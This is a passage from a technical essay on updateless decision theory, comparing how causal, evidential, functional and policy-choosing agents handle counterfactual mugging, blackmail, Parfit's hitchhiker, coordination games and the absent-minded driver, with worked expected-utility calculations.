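The last policy is the only one under which Bob learns nothing about the card. He announces one half, and Alice loses 25¢ whether the card is high or low. Compared with showing only low cards, this policy costs her 25¢ when the card is low and saves her 75¢ when it is high. The 25¢ corresponds to the $100 in counterfactual mugging, and the 75¢ to the $10,000. If Alice updates on seeing a low card, she no longer counts the 75¢ she would have saved with a high card, but she still counts the 25¢ loss.

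Bob needs no special powers for this. He only has to know how Alice tends to play, as a regular opponent might.

### When the response affects the input

The coin and the deal settle which input the agent receives in these two games. In other problems, the agent's response affects whether the input arrives at all. Take two policies that differ only in their response to an input *i*. The expected utility of either is:

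EU(*f*) = P(*i* | *f*) × EU(*f* | *i*) + P(not *i* | *f*) × EU(*f* | not *i*)

An updating agent compares the policies only by EU(*f* | *i*). In counterfactual mugging, it goes wrong because EU(*f* | not *i*) differs between the policies too. It can also go wrong if P(*i* | *f*) differs, since one response may bring about the input and the other prevent it.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example they call counterfactual blackmail. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

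Suppose the agent learns that the virus is out. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so an updating agent pays. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus. If the agent were certain to refuse, the researcher would never release it and the agent would lose nothing. The policy of paying therefore costs $100 million more than the policy of refusing, even though paying is cheaper once the virus is out.

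How firmly the agent should refuse depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If a researcher wrongly releases the virus against a refusing agent with probability *e*, refusing costs *e* × $150 million on average. That is less than $100 million as long as *e* is below two thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version with a $1,000 demand and a $1,000,000 loss, where the threshold is much lower, at 0.1%. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so it is better than paying. With an error rate of 0.11%, it costs $1,100, and an agent that evaluates its response without updating pays the blackmailer. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, which would still favour refusing.)

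In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the agent wants the input to arrive. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into the city if the agent promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left in the desert at $1,000,000.

Once in the city, an updating agent sees that paying costs $1,000 and keeping the money costs nothing. If it can foresee this, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it behind. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the two policies are worth:

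EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(keep) = 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

The input "I have reached the city" has a probability of 99% under one policy and 1% under the other. Updating on it removes the desert outcome from both policies' expected utility sums, and with it nearly all the difference between them.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. An agent that sees two full boxes can take both and get $1,001,000. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of taking both is worth about $11,000 on average, compared with about $990,000 for leaving the $1,000. Many people who would pay the driver would still take both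 boxes here, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid details of each story influence their intuitions.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem also gives a measure of what an agent loses by updating. An evidential agent takes one box in the ordinary problem but both when it can see the money. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it would therefore pay for a blindfold, to avoid information that an agent could have ignored.

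### XOR blackmail

Updating can also create a misleading correlation. Soares and Fallenstein imagine another researcher, who knows whether a scandal is about to hit a company in which the agent has invested. The agent gives this a probability of 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who is honest and predicts the agent perfectly, sends a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these statements is true:

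- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will not pay on receiving the message.

The message describes the whole arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares use termites instead of the scandal and call the problem XOR blackmail. XOR is short for "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, only on whether the message arrives. If the agent's policy is to pay, the message arrives whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. If its policy is to refuse, the message arrives only when there is a scandal.

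EU(pay) = 0.996 × (−$100m) + 0.004 × (−$150m) = −$100.2m

EU(refuse) = 0.004 × (−$150m) + 0.996 × $0 = −$0.6m

Before the message arrives, the agent's policy carries no information about the scandal. The message depends on both, so once the agent conditions on its arrival, learning either one would reveal the other. An evidential agent that compared the two policies under its prior would find no such correlation and would refuse.

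A causal agent also refuses, even though it updates on the message, because it sees that paying cannot prevent a scandal and would only cost another $100 million. Updating therefore does harm in this problem only when combined with evidential reasoning. In the hitchhiker's case, causal and evidential agents both update and both end up in the desert.

### Inputs that never arrive

Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is never wrong. The driver then leaves behind any hitchhiker who would not pay on reaching the city. But it is hard to say what "would not pay on reaching the city" means for a hitchhiker who never gets there, since its being in the city and refusing to pay contradicts the description of the problem. Counterfactual blackmail has the same difficulty, because an agent that refuses will never see the virus released. Counterfactual mugging does not, because the predictor asks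 for the $100 on tails whatever the agent is going to answer.

Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor, considered several ways to make sense of the driver's prediction. The history of the world doesn't show what the hitchhiker would choose, because the hitchhiker never gets to choose. One could alter a causal model to put the hitchhiker in the city, but the altered model describes an impossible situation, and nothing guarantees that a choice made there tells us about choices in possible ones. One could also suppose that the hitchhiker reasons about the contradiction itself, but only some agents can do that.

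Leong proposed talking about inputs instead of situations. The driver needs to know what the hitchhiker would do if it received the sights and sounds of the city as input, and she doesn't need to imagine it really being there. For a program, this input is a string of symbols, and the program must respond in some way, even if only by crashing or doing nothing. The string may describe an impossible situation, but the program can receive it without contradiction.

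Another contributor thought that the contradiction could be avoided more directly, by removing the agent from the description of the world wherever it appears and trying different actions in the gaps. Nothing left in the description then conflicts with any of the actions. Leong agreed that this gave the right answers, but he asked which property of a real hitchhiker corresponded to a gap filled with "refuse". On his own account, that property is how the hitchhiker responds to a certain input. He later noticed that updateless decision theory already separates inputs from the agent's model of the world. A policy needs an entry for every input, including those the agent will never see.

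These entries can determine what happens to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always does the opposite of whatever a predictor says it will do. An accurate predictor then cannot tell the agent its prediction. If the agent acts as predicted in some cases, the predictor can control its behaviour by choosing what to tell it. The agent can protect itself because how it would respond to each prediction determines which predictions can come true.

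If a refusing agent still finds the virus released, it might conclude that the researcher has made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that its refusal can also be understood another way. In a sense, the agent acts as if it cannot tell whether it is really observing the virus or is part of the researcher's prediction, because the researcher is working out what it would do on seeing the virus.

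### Which theories update?

Yudkowsky and Soares write causal, evidential and functional decision theory in the same notation, which makes it easy to see what each one does with an observation. Leaving out the symbols for the agent's beliefs and its model of the world, the rules are:

Evidential: choose the *a* that maximizes E[V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*]

Causal: choose the *a* that maximizes E[V | OBS = *x*, do(ACT = *a*)]

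Functional: choose the *a* that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)]

V is the utility, *x* is the observation, and "do" is the arrow-cutting step from causal decision theory. The causal and evidential rules both contain "OBS = *x*", so they take the observation as given. Functional decision theory (FDT) leaves that condition out. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and uses the observation to determine which output to vary. If it sees a full box, it varies what the function returns on "full", and everything that depends on that output varies too, including whether the box was full.

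One of the paper's worked examples is unclear on this point. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares write "OBS = full" inside the FDT agent's expectation. But their calculation includes the case where the box is empty, so the agent has not ruled that case out.

Applied to counterfactual mugging, the functional rule gives the $4,950 calculation, and the agent pays. The theories compare as follows:

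| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares present in their paper is a single-output rule. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares whole policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, which the paper doesn't discuss.

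Timeless decision theory (TDT) is harder to classify. Like FDT, it treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere, but it updates on its observations first. Soares described it as UDT made to take account of its input, and he was sure that it cannot trade with versions of itself that received other inputs. On that view, it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* instead calls TDT's answer undefined, and adds that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the game is repeated, because the agent then has a better chance of winning the $10,000 in the next round. That would also give a causal agent reason to pay, and Nesov's version of the problem rules it out.

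Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses a policy does better than one that updates whenever the two would act differently. The first agent can always adopt the policy that the updating agent would follow, so it loses nothing by considering others. They judge success by the agent's prior, and philosophers dispute whether that is the right measure once the agent has received the input.

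Giving up updating doesn't repair every fault in a theory. A causal agent that chose a policy in advance would refuse to pay in counterfactual blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein change the problem so that the researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from a copy of its original source code. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal agent considers the copy's behaviour independent of its own. If it expects the copy to pay, it expects the virus to be released whatever it does, and an agent that had rewritten itself to refuse would then lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. To do well here, the agent has to recognise that its decision and the copy's are the same.

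### Does an agent that considers one input have to update?

Kosoy's rule (5) considers only the input received and supposes that the precursor wrote a program beginning with a fixed response to it. Soares doubted that this rule would do well in counterfactual mugging. He thought that UDT can trade with counterfactual versions of itself *because* it chooses a strategy without regard to its input, and that an agent would lose this ability if it considered its input instead of all possible mappings from inputs to outputs.

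This conflates two uses of an input. An agent can use it to revise the probabilities of different worlds, or only to decide which of its outputs to vary. UDT1 uses it only in the second way. When it receives "tails, please pay $100", it compares paying with refusing on that one input, but still assigns probability one half to the world in which the coin landed heads. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing $0, so it pays without considering what it would do on any other input.

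The same holds for rule (5) if one reads its expected value as Kosoy wrote it. Her post does not work through this case, and the derivation that follows is an original one from her definitions. Let *i* be the input "tails, please pay $100". The universe program U tosses the coin. On tails, it runs the precursor's program on *i* and takes $100 from the agent if the program returns "pay". On heads, the predictor runs the same program on *i* and gives the agent $10,000 if it returns "pay". Every program in F(*i*, pay) begins by returning "pay" on *i*, so it gives the predictor the same answer whatever the rest of its code does. If supposing such an opening line doesn't change the probability of heads, then:

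E[U() | P() ∈ F(*i*, pay)] = 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

E[U() | P() ∈ F(*i*, refuse)] = $0

Rule (5) therefore pays. The condition after the bar specifies what the program would do with *i*, but does not include the fact that the agent has received *i*.

Soares's doubt would be justified if the expected value were conditioned on everything the agent knows when it decides. The agent knows that the coin came up tails, so the heads term would disappear and paying would be worth −$100. Kosoy's formula doesn't condition on this knowledge, but a programmer could easily add that condition by accident, for example by letting the agent calculate expected values from its current beliefs.

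The result also depends on what the predictor runs. If it runs only its own copy of rule (5), as in the anti-Newcomb problem, the heads term is the same whether or not the agent pays. Paying then costs $50 on average, so the agent refuses.

A harder case replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. An agent with enough computing power can calculate the digit, and may then give the other result a probability of zero when computing expected values, even though it never updated on an observation. An agent following rule (5) would then refuse to pay. In the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy connected this "logical" version of counterfactual mugging with Dai's question about a successor powerful enough to simulate its precursor, and expected a solution to the first to solve the second. Her suggestion to use only as much computing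 power as the precursor had would help in both cases, provided the precursor could not have calculated the digit either.

In Alice's card game, the choice a single-output rule recommends depends on what Alice expects she would do with the other card. Suppose she has a low card and considers changing only her response to it, without updating. If she expects that she would hide a high card, hiding the low one cuts her average loss from 50¢ to 25¢. But if she expects that she would show a high card, Bob will recognise a low card whether she shows it or not, so her average loss is 50¢ either way and the rule gives her no reason to hide it.

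## What is still lost by choosing one output at a time?

Alice may show her low card even if she doesn't update, because she is choosing one response while guessing at the other.

Wei Dai later found the same gap in his own theory. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his original post to 13 August 2009, and he published the correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, in February 2010. Dai wrote there that he had often described his agent as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then applying it to the input received, but his definition contained no such step. Until he came across an apparent counterexample, he had assumed that an agent would end up with the best function anyway if it chose each output well and took account of the logical links between its own instances.

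The two ideas were already mixed up in 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that in the urn problem, the agent could generate random functions that map lists of draws to predictions and look for those with the best average score, which is a search over policies. A commenter on the post proposed that an agent should ask what its creator, with enough time and computing power, would have written next to this input in a giant lookup table. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

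### The two formulas

McAllister writes out both versions. The agent has a list of programs it cares about, its candidates for the universe. *E* is a list of execution histories, one for each program, where an execution history is the full record of what a program does when it runs. U(*E*) is the utility of those histories. M is Dai's "mathematical intuition", which supplies the probabilities.

On input *X*, a UDT1 agent calculates this for every output *Y* and returns the *Y* with the highest value:

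EU(*Y*) = sum over *E* of M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent returned *Y* on *X*.

A UDT1.1 agent calculates this for every policy *f*, finds the best one, *f\**, and returns *f\**(*X*):

EU(*f*) = sum over *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

If the agent remembers *f\**, it never has to calculate another expected utility.

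In UDT1, M also has to estimate what the agent would do on its other inputs, and the formula doesn't specify how.

### Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's counterexample, two copies of an agent must each choose A or B without communicating. One copy knows it is number 1, and the other knows it is number 2. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Both want to maximize the total.

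| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies exist in the same world, so learning "I am number 1" doesn't rule out any possible world. An agent that updates on this information therefore has the same problem as one that doesn't.

Suppose each copy runs UDT1 and expects the other to choose B with probability 0.6. Copy 1 calculates that A is worth 0.6 × $20 = $12 and B is worth 0.4 × $20 = $8, so it chooses A. Copy 2 does the same calculation about copy 1 and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

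The copies' expectations were wrong, since each was in fact certain to choose A. Some obvious corrections don't help. If each copy reasons that the other runs the same program and will therefore choose the same letter, both letters are worth $0. If each is sure the other will choose the opposite letter, both are worth $20. Either way the letters tie, and copies that break ties alphabetically both choose A. Tossing a coin is better, since independent tosses differ half the time and earn $10 on average.

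A UDT1.1 agent compares four policies. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are both worth $20, and it takes whichever comes first alphabetically. Both copies run the same search and settle on the same policy, but each looks up the entry for its own input, so they choose different letters and get the $20.

The problem remains even without a tie between the two good policies. Suppose the copies get $12 each if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and still $10 each for the reverse. With the same expectations as before, A is worth $14.40 to copy 1 and B is worth $8. For copy 2, A is worth $12 and B is worth $9.60. Both choose A again, although there is now a single best policy.

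In Dai's example, the agent hears its number before it hears the rules of the game. A whole-policy agent therefore has to treat everything it has heard as input and decide how to respond to each version of the message. If it took "I am number 1" as given before looking for the best policy, it would again have to guess what copy 2 will do.

### Ten dollars or twenty dollars

In another game, the agent's low expectations of itself come true, whereas a bad guess about the other copy can at least turn out to be false.

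Someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result, and asks it to choose $10 or $20. The agent gets the amount it chose if it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Otherwise it gets nothing.

Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent thinks that on tails it would have chosen $10 with probability *q*. If it chooses $10 now, it gets $10 whenever the two answers match, whichever way the coin lands. If it chooses $20, the same holds for $20:

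EU($10) = 0.5 × 10*q* + 0.5 × 10*q* = 10*q*

EU($20) = 0.5 × 20(1 − *q*) + 0.5 × 20(1 − *q*) = 20(1 − *q*)

The agent chooses $10 if 10*q* is greater than 20(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 2/3. At *q* = 0.7, choosing $10 is worth $7 and choosing $20 is worth $6. An agent that updated on heads would keep only the heads terms and double them, which gives the same totals, so its threshold is also 2/3.

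If the agent has the same doubts about itself when it sees tails, it chooses $10 then too. It gets $10 whichever way the coin lands, and because its prediction about itself was right, it has even more reason to choose $10 the next time it plays. A UDT1.1 agent chooses $20 from the start because it compares "$20 on both" with "$10 on both" directly.

An agent could avoid this trap by assuming that its answers on heads and tails always match, but this assumption doesn't help in Dai's game.

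| What the agent expects of its other response | Dai's game | The coin game |
|---|---|---|
| The same as this one | A and B both look worthless | It chooses $20 |
| Different from this one | A and B both look worth $20, so both copies choose A | $10 and $20 both look worthless |
| Independent of this one (60% B, or 70% $10) | Both copies choose A | It chooses $10 on either result |

No fixed assumption about how the agent's responses to different inputs are related works for both games. To find the right assumption, the agent has to know which combination of responses is good, which is what a whole-policy rule determines.

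Kosoy's rule (5) has the same weakness. In Dai's game, a precursor writes one program that both copies run. Copy 1 imagines that the program begins "if the input is 1, return A", and has to guess what the rest of the program returns on 2. Copy 2 does the same with the inputs swapped. If each thinks the rest probably returns B, both choose A. In the coin game, the agent chooses $10 if it assigns a probability above 2/3 to the rest of the program choosing $10 when the coin lands the other way.

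Rule (5) lets the agent reason about the person who wrote the program. A sensible programmer who wrote "$20" for heads would have written "$20" for tails as well, so an agent that trusts its precursor chooses $20. But trusting the precursor doesn't help in Dai's game. A sensible programmer who wrote "A" for 1 would have written "B" for 2, and one who wrote "B" for 1 would have written "A" for 2. Each copy therefore expects $20 from either letter, and if both break the tie in the same way, they get nothing. Kosoy's other rules, which evaluate a complete table or program, avoid this problem as long as the copies break ties between *programs* in the same way.

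### McAllister's defence of UDT1

McAllister didn't think that Dai's game showed a fault in UDT1. The theory leaves M unspecified, and with a suitable M a UDT1 agent wins. He gave an example in which M is certain of the following:

| Supposition | What M expects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B | $20 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | Copy 2 chooses B | $0 |
| Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 1 chooses A | $0 |
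| Copy 2 chooses B | Copy 1 chooses A | $20 |

Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so nobody needs UDT1.1.

Vladimir Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, called this cheating. By choosing M to suit the game, one can make a UDT1 agent do anything, including the worst thing possible. M is supposed to be a general method of reasoning about what would happen in each game.

McAllister answered with three conditions that don't mention which outcome is good. M should assign certainty to one outcome for each output. It should be accurate, so that the agent gets the utility it expects. And if someone changed the program's output on one input and left its output on the other alone, the result should match M's prediction. He then worked through the possible Ms for Dai's game case by case. The only ones that met all three conditions were the one above and its mirror image, in which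 copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 chooses A, and both win. The programmer still has to pick one, but an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is enough.

Nesov doubted that M could reach certainty by honest reasoning, since nothing in the game determines which of the two winning arrangements will occur. He thought M should be uncertain, but conceded that a slight lean toward one of them might be enough for the copies to coordinate. McAllister himself suspected that the third condition was too simple for other games.

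The coin game confirms his suspicion. An agent that chooses $10 on both results meets all of McAllister's conditions but gets only half of what it could have had. Under its M, it is certain that choosing $10 yields $10, and that choosing $20 on one result yields nothing, because the answer on the other result would still be $10. These beliefs are certain, accurate and right about changes, as the conditions require. The conditions rule out policies that the agent could improve by changing one output. In Dai's game that leaves only the best policies, because if both copies choose A, either could improve the outcome by switching to B, but in the coin game it also leaves "$10 on both".

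Dai wasn't sure that McAllister had answered Nesov, and asked instead whether the method would work for agents with different preferences. He described a game for two such agents, otherwise identical, who each choose C or D and cannot randomise. If both choose the same letter, they get nothing. If they choose different letters, the one who chose C gets 4 and the one who chose D gets 5. Dai saw no principled way for them to decide who gets the 5, and he thought that if McAllister's method couldn't handle such games, the argument about UDT1 might not matter much.

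UDT1.1 doesn't handle them either. Dai described his fix as straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and preferences, because they then agree on the best policy. When they want different things, there may be no policy that is best for all of them.

### When is it enough to change one output?

The coin game has only four policies, so it is easy to see where a single-output agent gets stuck.

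| On heads | On tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

Changing only one answer in the first row reduces the payoff to $0. The agent has to change both answers together to reach the last row.

Changing one output cannot improve the best policy, since the result would just be another policy. But a policy that no single change can improve is not always the best, as the first row of the table shows. In game theory, if we treat each input as a separate player and give all the players the same payoff, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by acting differently alone. The best policy is always an equilibrium of this game, but there may be worse ones.

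How much an agent loses by choosing one output at a time therefore depends on how its responses combine. Problems fall into three classes:

| How the responses combine | Expected utility of policy *f* | What is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate: each payoff depends only on the output given there | Sum over *i* of P(*i*) × *u*(*i*, *f*(*i*)) | An updating rule |
| Additive: an output affects payoffs elsewhere, but the effects add up | Sum over *i* of *v*(*i*, *f*(*i*)) | A single-output rule |
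| Interacting: the effect of one output depends on the others | No such sum | In general, only a whole-policy rule |

In the table, *u*(*i*, *o*) is the expected utility of output *o* after the agent receives input *i*, and *v*(*i*, *o*) is the total contribution, under the prior, of giving *o* on *i*, including its effects in cases where the agent receives a different input.

The umbrella problem is separate, and so is much of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The forum post *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) tried to bring the two subjects together. Paul Christiano replied that in the post's setting, the policy affects the world only through the actions the agent takes. What the agent would do after observing *X* matters only once it has observed *X*, so the agent loses nothing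 by updating, and causal, evidential and updateless agents all behave alike.

In counterfactual mugging, paying in response to "tails, please pay $100" adds $4,950 to the agent's expected winnings and refusing adds nothing, whatever the agent would do on any other input. The symmetric version asks for payment on both heads and tails. If the reward on each result depends only on whether the agent would have paid on the opposite one, each decision to pay adds $4,950, for a total of $9,900. A UDT1 agent can therefore choose each response separately and still get the full amount.

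Both coordination games are interacting, and so is Alice's card game.

Interaction between outputs does no harm if it never changes which output is best. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent does on seeing two full boxes. If the agent would take the $1,000 when the second box is empty, then leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth $979,010 more in expectation than taking it. If the agent would leave the $1,000 even when the second box is empty, the difference is $979,990. The two responses interact, but an agent that considers only the case of two full boxes still chooses correctly, whatever it expects to do when the second box is empty.

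This also settles a disagreement about a game that a LessWrong contributor proposed as a test case for UDT1.1. An experimenter tells Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press, and their instructions may differ. If both obey, they win $500, if only one does, they win $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. The contributor thought of UDT1 as an agent that searches for proofs, such as "if everyone told to press button 1 does so, we win $500". No such proof is available when Bob's instruction might be different, because his response to *that* instruction is still open. Another contributor saw no difficulty, since obeying is better anyway, and this is correct if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. If Bob obeys with probability *c*, the pair's expected winnings are $100 + $400*c* if Alice obeys and $100*c* if she doesn't. A single-output rule therefore fails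 this game only if the agent insists on proof.

### Radner's condition

Economists had studied the same question long before Dai. In a team problem, several people want the same thing but have different information, and each has to act on what he or she knows. A company with sales offices in different cities is an example. A policy is a rule for what each member does with each piece of information. In 1962, the economist Roy Radner asked when a policy must be the best one if no member can improve it by acting differently alone.

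His condition applies when the decisions are numbers on a continuous scale, such as prices or quantities. The payoff has to be smooth. It also has to be concave in all the decisions taken together, which means that averaging two sets of decisions never gives a lower payoff than the average of their payoffs. Under these and some technical assumptions, a policy that no single member can improve is the best policy.

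Suppose a better policy exists, and the team moves a little way towards it. The payoff is concave, so it starts rising immediately. It is also smooth, so its rate of increase is the sum of the rates from each member's change alone. At least one of those rates must be positive, so that member could have improved the payoff without the others changing anything.

For example, suppose an agent names a number *x* on heads and *y* on tails, and its payoff either way is 3*x* + 3*y* + *xy* − *x*² − *y*². The term *xy* makes the responses interact, so if the agent expects to name *y* on tails, its best number on heads is (*y* + 3)/2. The only pair in which each number is the best reply to the other is 3 and 3, which gives the highest possible payoff of 9. So there is no worse pair, like "$10 on both", that the agent can't improve by changing just one number.

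A single-output agent still needs accurate expectations. If it expects to name 1 on the other result, it names 2, and if it does this on both results, it gets 8. If it then expects 2, it names 2.5, and if it then expects 2.5, it names 2.75, and so on towards 3. Radner's condition guarantees that an agent with correct expectations about itself has the best policy, but not that its expectations are correct.

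Both parts of the condition matter. The coin game fails because the agent can't choose a point halfway between its options, and if it randomises between them, the payoff is lower in between. A kink in the payoff can also cause failure. Suppose two people carry a table and want its lower end as high as possible. The payoff is concave, but when the table is level, neither person can raise the lower end alone.

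### The absent-minded driver

Christiano suggested that forgetfulness is one way problems can stop being separate. If an agent keeps no record of where it has been, one decision can take effect at several points. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997.

A man is driving home at night along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. He can, however, decide to continue with some probability *p* at every exit he comes to. His expected utility is:

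EU(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he always continued, he would get 1, and if he always took the exit, he would get 0.

The driver has only one input, "I am at an exit", so UDT1 and UDT1.1 give the same answer if the output is the probability of continuing. The difficulty arises for a driver who updates. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so when he finds himself at an exit, he might put the probability that it is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60%. If he holds this figure fixed, the best *p* for both exits comes out as 1/3. But a driver who always used 1/3 would have an expected payoff of only 1. The error is in using the 60%, which was correct for his old plan, to evaluate a new one.

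He avoids this mistake if he reconsiders only what to do *here* and assumes he will follow the plan at any other exit. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and taking it is worth 0. If it is the second, continuing is worth 1 and taking it is worth 4.

EU(continue) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

EU(take the exit) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

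### Taylor's theorem

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, who worked on the foundations of decision theory for AI, proved a more general version of this result. She considered agents without memory, whose actions depend only on their current observation, in problems that end after a finite number of steps on average. Her agent updates on its observation and evaluates actions causally, holding the rest of its policy fixed. Like the driver, it weights each situation it might be in by how often it expects to be there under its current policy. Philosophers call this weighting the self-indication assumption.

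Taylor showed that if a policy is the best one under the prior, this updating causal agent will never see a reason to depart from it. In her proof, she makes one action slightly more likely on one observation and adds up the effects over every occasion when the agent makes that observation. The total is proportional to the gain the updating agent calculates. If the agent calculated a gain from a different action, then making that action slightly more likely would have improved the policy, so the policy wasn't the best one.

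The theorem applies to counterfactual mugging if the predictor works by simulating the agent. On tails, the predictor asks the real agent to pay, and on heads it asks a simulation. An agent that hears the request can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950, the same as under the prior, so an updating causal agent pays. An agent that is certain it isn't the simulation would refuse.

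However, the updating agent may also stick with a much worse policy. Dai gave an example that changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The best plan is to continue at both exits. But suppose the driver's policy is always to take the exit. He then knows he is at the first one, because he never gets any further. If he continued, he would follow his policy at the second exit and get 0, so he takes the first exit and gets 1. Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy". A UDT1 agent doesn't make this mistake. Its output is the same wherever it has the same input, so it counts continuing as continuing at both exits, which is worth 2, and chooses that.

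Caspar Oesterheld found a corresponding result for an evidential agent that updates. The agent divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the points on that trip where it makes the observation, following the self-sampling assumption. On a trip past both exits, each exit gets half of the trip's probability, and the halves add up again when the agent calculates its expected utility. For the original driver, that expected utility is exactly 4*p* − 3*p*², so the agent also chooses *p* = 2/3, and with Dai's payoffs it continues.

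Dai concluded that the rules differ in how much they can coordinate. The updating causal agent can't coordinate even between two occasions when it observes the same thing. Oesterheld's evidential agent can, but it holds its responses to other observations fixed, so it may still choose $10 in the coin game. Dai thought UDT1 could probably coordinate across different observations in some cases, when M finds the right links between them, but that other cases needed UDT1.1.

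### Evidence from plans

An agent can also take account of its later responses without giving up updating. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, studied agents that act several times and observe something after each action. They found two ways to extend evidential decision theory to this setting, which differ in what the agent treats as evidence about its next observation:

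Action version: P(next observation | history, next action)

Policy version: P(next observation | history, next action, plan for all later actions)

Their example involves a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of having the parasite but doesn't cause it. The agent can first visit a doctor, who will test for the parasite and remove it. Later, the agent may meet a kitten. Seeing the doctor lowers the agent's utility by 4, being ill lowers it by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1.

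Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance of having the parasite. If we ignore the kitten, skipping the doctor has an expected loss of 5, so the action version sees the doctor. The policy version takes its plan not to pet any kitten it meets as evidence that it is healthy. If this evidence lowers the probability of infection below 40%, the expected loss from skipping the doctor falls below 4, and the agent stays at home, even though it may never meet a kitten and the plan does not make it healthy.

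So an agent can do worse by considering more of its own responses if it mistakes a correlation for something it controls. In XOR blackmail, comparing policies under the prior stopped an evidential agent from acting on a false correlation, because nothing linked its policy to the scandal. Here, the agent's model links the policy itself to the parasite, so comparing policies doesn't remove the link.

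Causal decision theory has only one extension of this kind. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent cuts the arrows leading into its later actions as well as its next action, its beliefs about the next observation stay the same, because a plan for later actions is then not evidence about anything that comes before them.

The policy version of evidential theory differs from UDT1.1 because it still updates. An agent using it conditions on the history so far and must choose a plan that it will still want to follow when the time comes. Like the evidential agent that would pay for a blindfold, it would avoid looking inside the closed box in Newcomb's problem, whereas a UDT1.1 agent could look and still take one box.

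The requirement that the agent will still want to follow its plan does protect it from one kind of mistake. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent might plan to do something very out of character if it rains, so that rain becomes less likely given the plan. It can't, because once it was raining, the strange action would usually not be the best one. UDT1.1 has no such requirement, and relies instead on M correctly modelling the weather as unaffected by a plan for rainy days.

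## What does it cost to choose a response to every input?

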